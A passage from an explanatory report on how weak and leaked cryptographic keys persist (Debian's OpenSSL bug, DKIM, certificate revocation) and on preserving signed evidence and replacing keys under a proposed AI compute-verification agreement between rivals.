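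Almost six months later, 30% of the servers that had been weak at the start were still weak. Organisations that used one certificate on several servers tended to replace it faster. When the team grouped servers that shared a certificate, 49% of the groups were still weak at the end.

Administrators usually repair serious software flaws in a burst. After an earlier OpenSSL flaw, they did most of their patching within two weeks and almost none after a month. Owners replaced certificates weakened by the Debian bug much more gradually. The pace increased over roughly the first 45 days, and many owners were still replacing certificates after five months.

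Expiry explains part of this. Owners normally renew certificates every year or two, and 34% of all the servers in the survey changed theirs during the 173 days. Routine renewal therefore removed many weak keys, even if the owner had never heard of the bug. But when the team excluded certificates within 30 days of expiring, many replacements still came after day 75.

Yilek and colleagues suggest that some administrators may have had good reason to wait before replacing weak keys. An intruder can take over an unpatched server on the first day, whereas an eavesdropper with a server's private key learns a little more each day. A new certificate also did little to stop impersonation, because most browsers did not check whether the old one had been revoked, so an attacker could keep using it.

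Owners of 2,048-bit keys replaced them sooner than owners of the usual 1,024-bit keys, probably because people who had chosen longer keys cared more about security. Certificates on several servers disappeared at 1.77 times the rate of those on only one. Self-signed certificates, which owners make without an outside issuer, disappeared at 0.41 times the rate of those from large issuers. Owners whose certificates were due to expire during the survey were slower at first but caught up after about 100 days.

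The sample favoured busy servers that interested people at an American university. Only 2% of its certificates were self-signed, compared with 44% in a random scan by the same team. Owners of self-signed certificates were slow to act, so the survey probably understates how long weak keys lasted on the internet as a whole. The team also missed the first four days, although records from VeriSign, a large issuer, suggest that few of its customers had replaced weak keys by then.

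Issuers made the problem worse by continuing to certify weak keys. The team saw 34 weak certificates replaced with other weak ones. In 24 of these cases, an issuer had certified the same key again, and in five more it had certified a new weak key. Issuers were checking for Debian keys, but either not every time or against incomplete lists. Another 22 servers switched from a sound certificate to a weak one.

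### Debian's keys in later years

A 2013 scan, cited by Heninger, found Debian's weak keys on 31,111 SSH servers, or 0.34% of those with RSA keys. By 2024 they had become rare. *Surveying public keys used on the Internet* (Lenski, 2025) found them on 12 SSH servers in a collection of about 600,000 server keys, and found none among about 11 million keys from recent public logs of website certificates, whose issuers now check for them. It also found 14 on servers with self-signed certificates, which no issuer checks.

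Code-hosting sites, which let users log in with SSH keys, have been less strict. Bäumer and colleagues collected 10.4 million RSA keys from GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad in January 2025 and found about 113 with Debian's flaw. Most were on Launchpad, which belongs to Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. When they uploaded a new test key with the same flaw, all three sites accepted it. GitHub closed their report as out of scope.

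The flaw lasted longest in email. Under a system called DKIM, a company publishes a public key in its domain name records, and its mail servers sign outgoing messages with the matching private key. In *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, Böck (2024) checked 355,055 of these records and found weak Debian keys in 855, or 0.24%. Those 855 records contained only 22 different keys, because 777 of them shared the same one, most through a company called Cakemail. Anyone could have forged signed email from some addresses at companies such as Cisco and Oracle.

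DKIM became a standard in 2007, while Debian's package was still faulty, and it doesn't require anyone to change keys. Böck suspects that companies set up their records then and never changed them. Seznam, a Czech email provider, dismissed Böck's warning because it no longer signed with the weak key. But receiving servers accept any signature that matches a published key, so Seznam had to delete the record to stop forgers from using it.

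### Getting checkers to reject old keys

Companies that issue website certificates must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if its private key is compromised, according to Böck's *Leaked private keys and revocations based on fake private keys*. The rules quoted in Mozilla's *SHECA* also require revocation if the owner clearly used a faulty method to make the key. An issuer therefore has to revoke certificates affected by a flaw like ROCA even if nobody has broken their keys.

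But issuers often don't know that a key is compromised, and owners rarely tell them. In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) checked 945,560 accidentally published private keys against Google's records of website certificates. Owners have to replace leaked keys in the same way as weak ones. In September 2025, 2,622 of the keys still had valid certificates. Issuers had revoked the certificates of only 80 others, and cited key compromise in just three of those revocations.

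The team sent more than 4,300 emails to warn owners and received 54 replies. It then reported 2,193 certificates directly to the issuers, with proof that it had the private keys. The issuers revoked most of them within 48 hours, according to GitGuardian's *Certificates Exposed*.

Revocation protects people only if their software has a record of it. Browsers used to check each certificate with its issuer, which was slow and let an attacker replay a pre-revocation response for up to a week. Chrome now relies on a short list of high-risk certificates, while Firefox downloads compressed data on revoked certificates every 12 hours. Each maker of software that checks certificates has to act separately. According to MK's *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup*, the browser makers, the developers of the programming language Go and the internet company Cloudflare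 each had to respond to eMudhra's one-byte keys.

Expiry is more dependable, because a checker can read the end date in the certificate. Issuers and browser makers have agreed to cut the maximum life of a website certificate to 47 days by March 2029. A shorter life removes a weak key only if the owner generates a new key at each renewal, and many owners don't. Ferry and colleagues found one leaked key in 4,614 certificates over three years.

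### What an old signature still proves

Replacing a weak key protects future records but not those already signed with it. If someone could have calculated the private key, a valid signature no longer shows which device made a record, or when. The date in the record doesn't help, because a forger can put any date in a record and then sign it.

Suppose a power meter in a data centre signs hourly readings, starting on 1 January 2027 with a sound key. On 1 July 2027, an update makes it create a new key with a faulty generator. Researchers announce the flaw on 1 January 2029, and an inspector installs a sound key the same day. From January 2028, the verifier receives a hash of the log at the end of each month. An inspector also reads the meter's running total in person on 1 July 2028 and 1 January 2029.

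| Records | Evidence besides the weak key | What the verifier can trust |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2027 | Signatures from the earlier, sound key | All readings |
| July to December 2027 | None | Nothing without other evidence |
| January to June 2028 | Monthly hashes | That nobody has changed the readings since sending the hash |
| July to December 2028 | Monthly hashes and two readings in person | The same, and the total for the six months |
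| From January 2029 | Signatures from the new, sound key | All readings |

The earliest records are safe because the weak private key can't produce signatures that match the earlier public key. The verifier must also reject any record dated before July 2027 that carries the weak key's signature.

Like the signed log described earlier, the hash rules out only changes made after it was sent, so the prover could have forged January's readings before sending it on 31 January 2028. The verifier usually can't tell when the prover found the flaw, so it has to assume that forgery was possible from the day the meter started using the weak key.

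The readings taken in person further limit what a forger could have changed. If the running total rose by 2 million kilowatt-hours between the two visits, the hourly readings for those six months must add up to 2 million. A forger could move consumption from one night to another, but couldn't hide any of it without tampering with the meter.

Doubtful records may still be genuine. The verifier can compare the readings from late 2027 with electricity bills, accounts from staff or its own earlier copies. It should also ask who would gain from a forgery. A prover has no obvious reason to forge a reading that shows its own violation, but it could claim that a rival forged it.

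### Preserving evidence before a key fails

An independent timestamp works like a hash sent to the verifier, except that a third party confirms the date. The device sends a hash of the record to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. If the device's key later proves weak, the service's signature still shows that the record existed by the stamped time. The service must not generate its own key with the same faulty library.

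Publishing the hash avoids relying on the service's key. The company Surety began printing a weekly hash in the New York Times in 1995. To change a record undetected after that, a forger would have to replace the printed copies in libraries.

Witnesses are separate parties who each sign the log's latest hash after checking that entries have only been added to it. If an inspector accepts only hashes that most of the witnesses have signed, the prover can't show different versions to different inspectors without the witnesses' help. Someone also has to preserve the log. Ferry and colleagues point out that operators of the public certificate logs don't promise to keep old entries. In January 2026, Cloudflare offered only its logs for 2025 to 2027. The programmer Filippo Valsorda has started an archive of older logs.

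Forward-secure signatures limit the damage if someone steals a key. In a simple version, a device generates a key pair for each month and publishes all the public keys in advance. At the end of each month, it erases that month's private key. A thief who opens the device in October can't sign records for September. More compact schemes use one public key and calculate each month's private key from the previous month's with a function that nobody can reverse.

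This would help against an owner who extracts the current key by measuring the chip, as in EUCLEAK. It would not help against Debian's bug or ROCA, because all the monthly keys would be weak. Erasing a key also doesn't help if an attacker can compute it from its signatures. With PuTTY's flaw, 58 signatures are enough, and a meter that signed every hour would produce that many in less than two and a half days.

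| Method | Must start beforehand? | Protection if the key is guessable |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes sent to the verifier | Yes | Against later changes |
| Independent timestamps | Yes | Against later changes |
| Witnesses | Yes | Against later changes and conflicting versions |
| Forward-secure signatures | Yes | None |
| Exchanging hashes of all records when the flaw is announced | No | Only against changes after that day |
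| Comparing copies that other parties already hold | No, but the copies must exist | Against changes since they received the copies |

### Replacing keys under an agreement between rivals

No AI agreement of this kind exists yet, so any rules for such an emergency are only proposals. One proposal would require manufacturers and governments to report a flaw to all parties at the same time. If one side heard first, only it could forge evidence until the others found out. Infineon knew about ROCA for almost seven months before Estonia did.

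Such a duty would be hard to enforce on governments, since an intelligence agency that finds a flaw can keep quiet. The agreement could make reporting easier by letting a government prove that a key is weak without revealing how it broke the key. The other side would choose a random message, and the government would sign it with the weak key. Issuers of website certificates already accept a signature as proof that a key has leaked. Requiring a signature would also stop a party from using a false alarm to suspend inspections.

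The parties would then have to decide how long checks may lapse while they replace keys. One approach is to calculate what the prover could do in that time. Suppose the agreement bans training runs of more than 2.4 million chip-hours, and a data centre has 10,000 chips:

2,400,000 / (10,000 × 24) = 10 days

A limit of five days would leave some margin, but the prover could save a half-trained model and continue training it during another lapse, so the limit should apply to the total length of all lapses.

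Five days might be too short to certify new keys in person. With eight chips in each server, inspectors would have to visit 1,250 servers. At 20 minutes a server, ten inspectors would need about 42 hours each, or slightly more than five eight-hour days.

The Debian survey suggests that many owners would miss a deadline with no penalty. An agreement could make device certificates expire every month and forbid renewal with a known weak key. The verifier would then stop accepting a device's reports unless its owner had replaced the key.

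Other checks would have to cover the gap. Baker and colleagues expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to need relatively little preparation, and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. Inspectors could also stay at the data centre, read the power meters themselves and put physical seals on the network cabinets. The strictest option is to switch the chips off until they have new keys. Inspectors could easily confirm from the power supply that the chips were off, but the owner couldn't use them during that time.

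If the weak keys are in the chips' fuses, the owner can replace them only by replacing the chips, which would cost about $300 million for 10,000 chips. The parties could instead keep the chips and stop relying on their signatures. Baker and colleagues suggest that some network taps and sensors could be added to insecure chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. The parties could also seal each chip in an enclosure with a separate security module that has a sound key. The module's signature would show only that the module was present, so inspectors would have to check the seal to confirm that the chip was still with it.

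If the parties keep the chips, they should also agree on a date to retire them. Heninger reports that after the company Innominate published a warning in 2012 about weak keys in its network security devices, its new devices were sound, but owners did not patch the old ones. The number of vulnerable devices stayed about the same until 2016.
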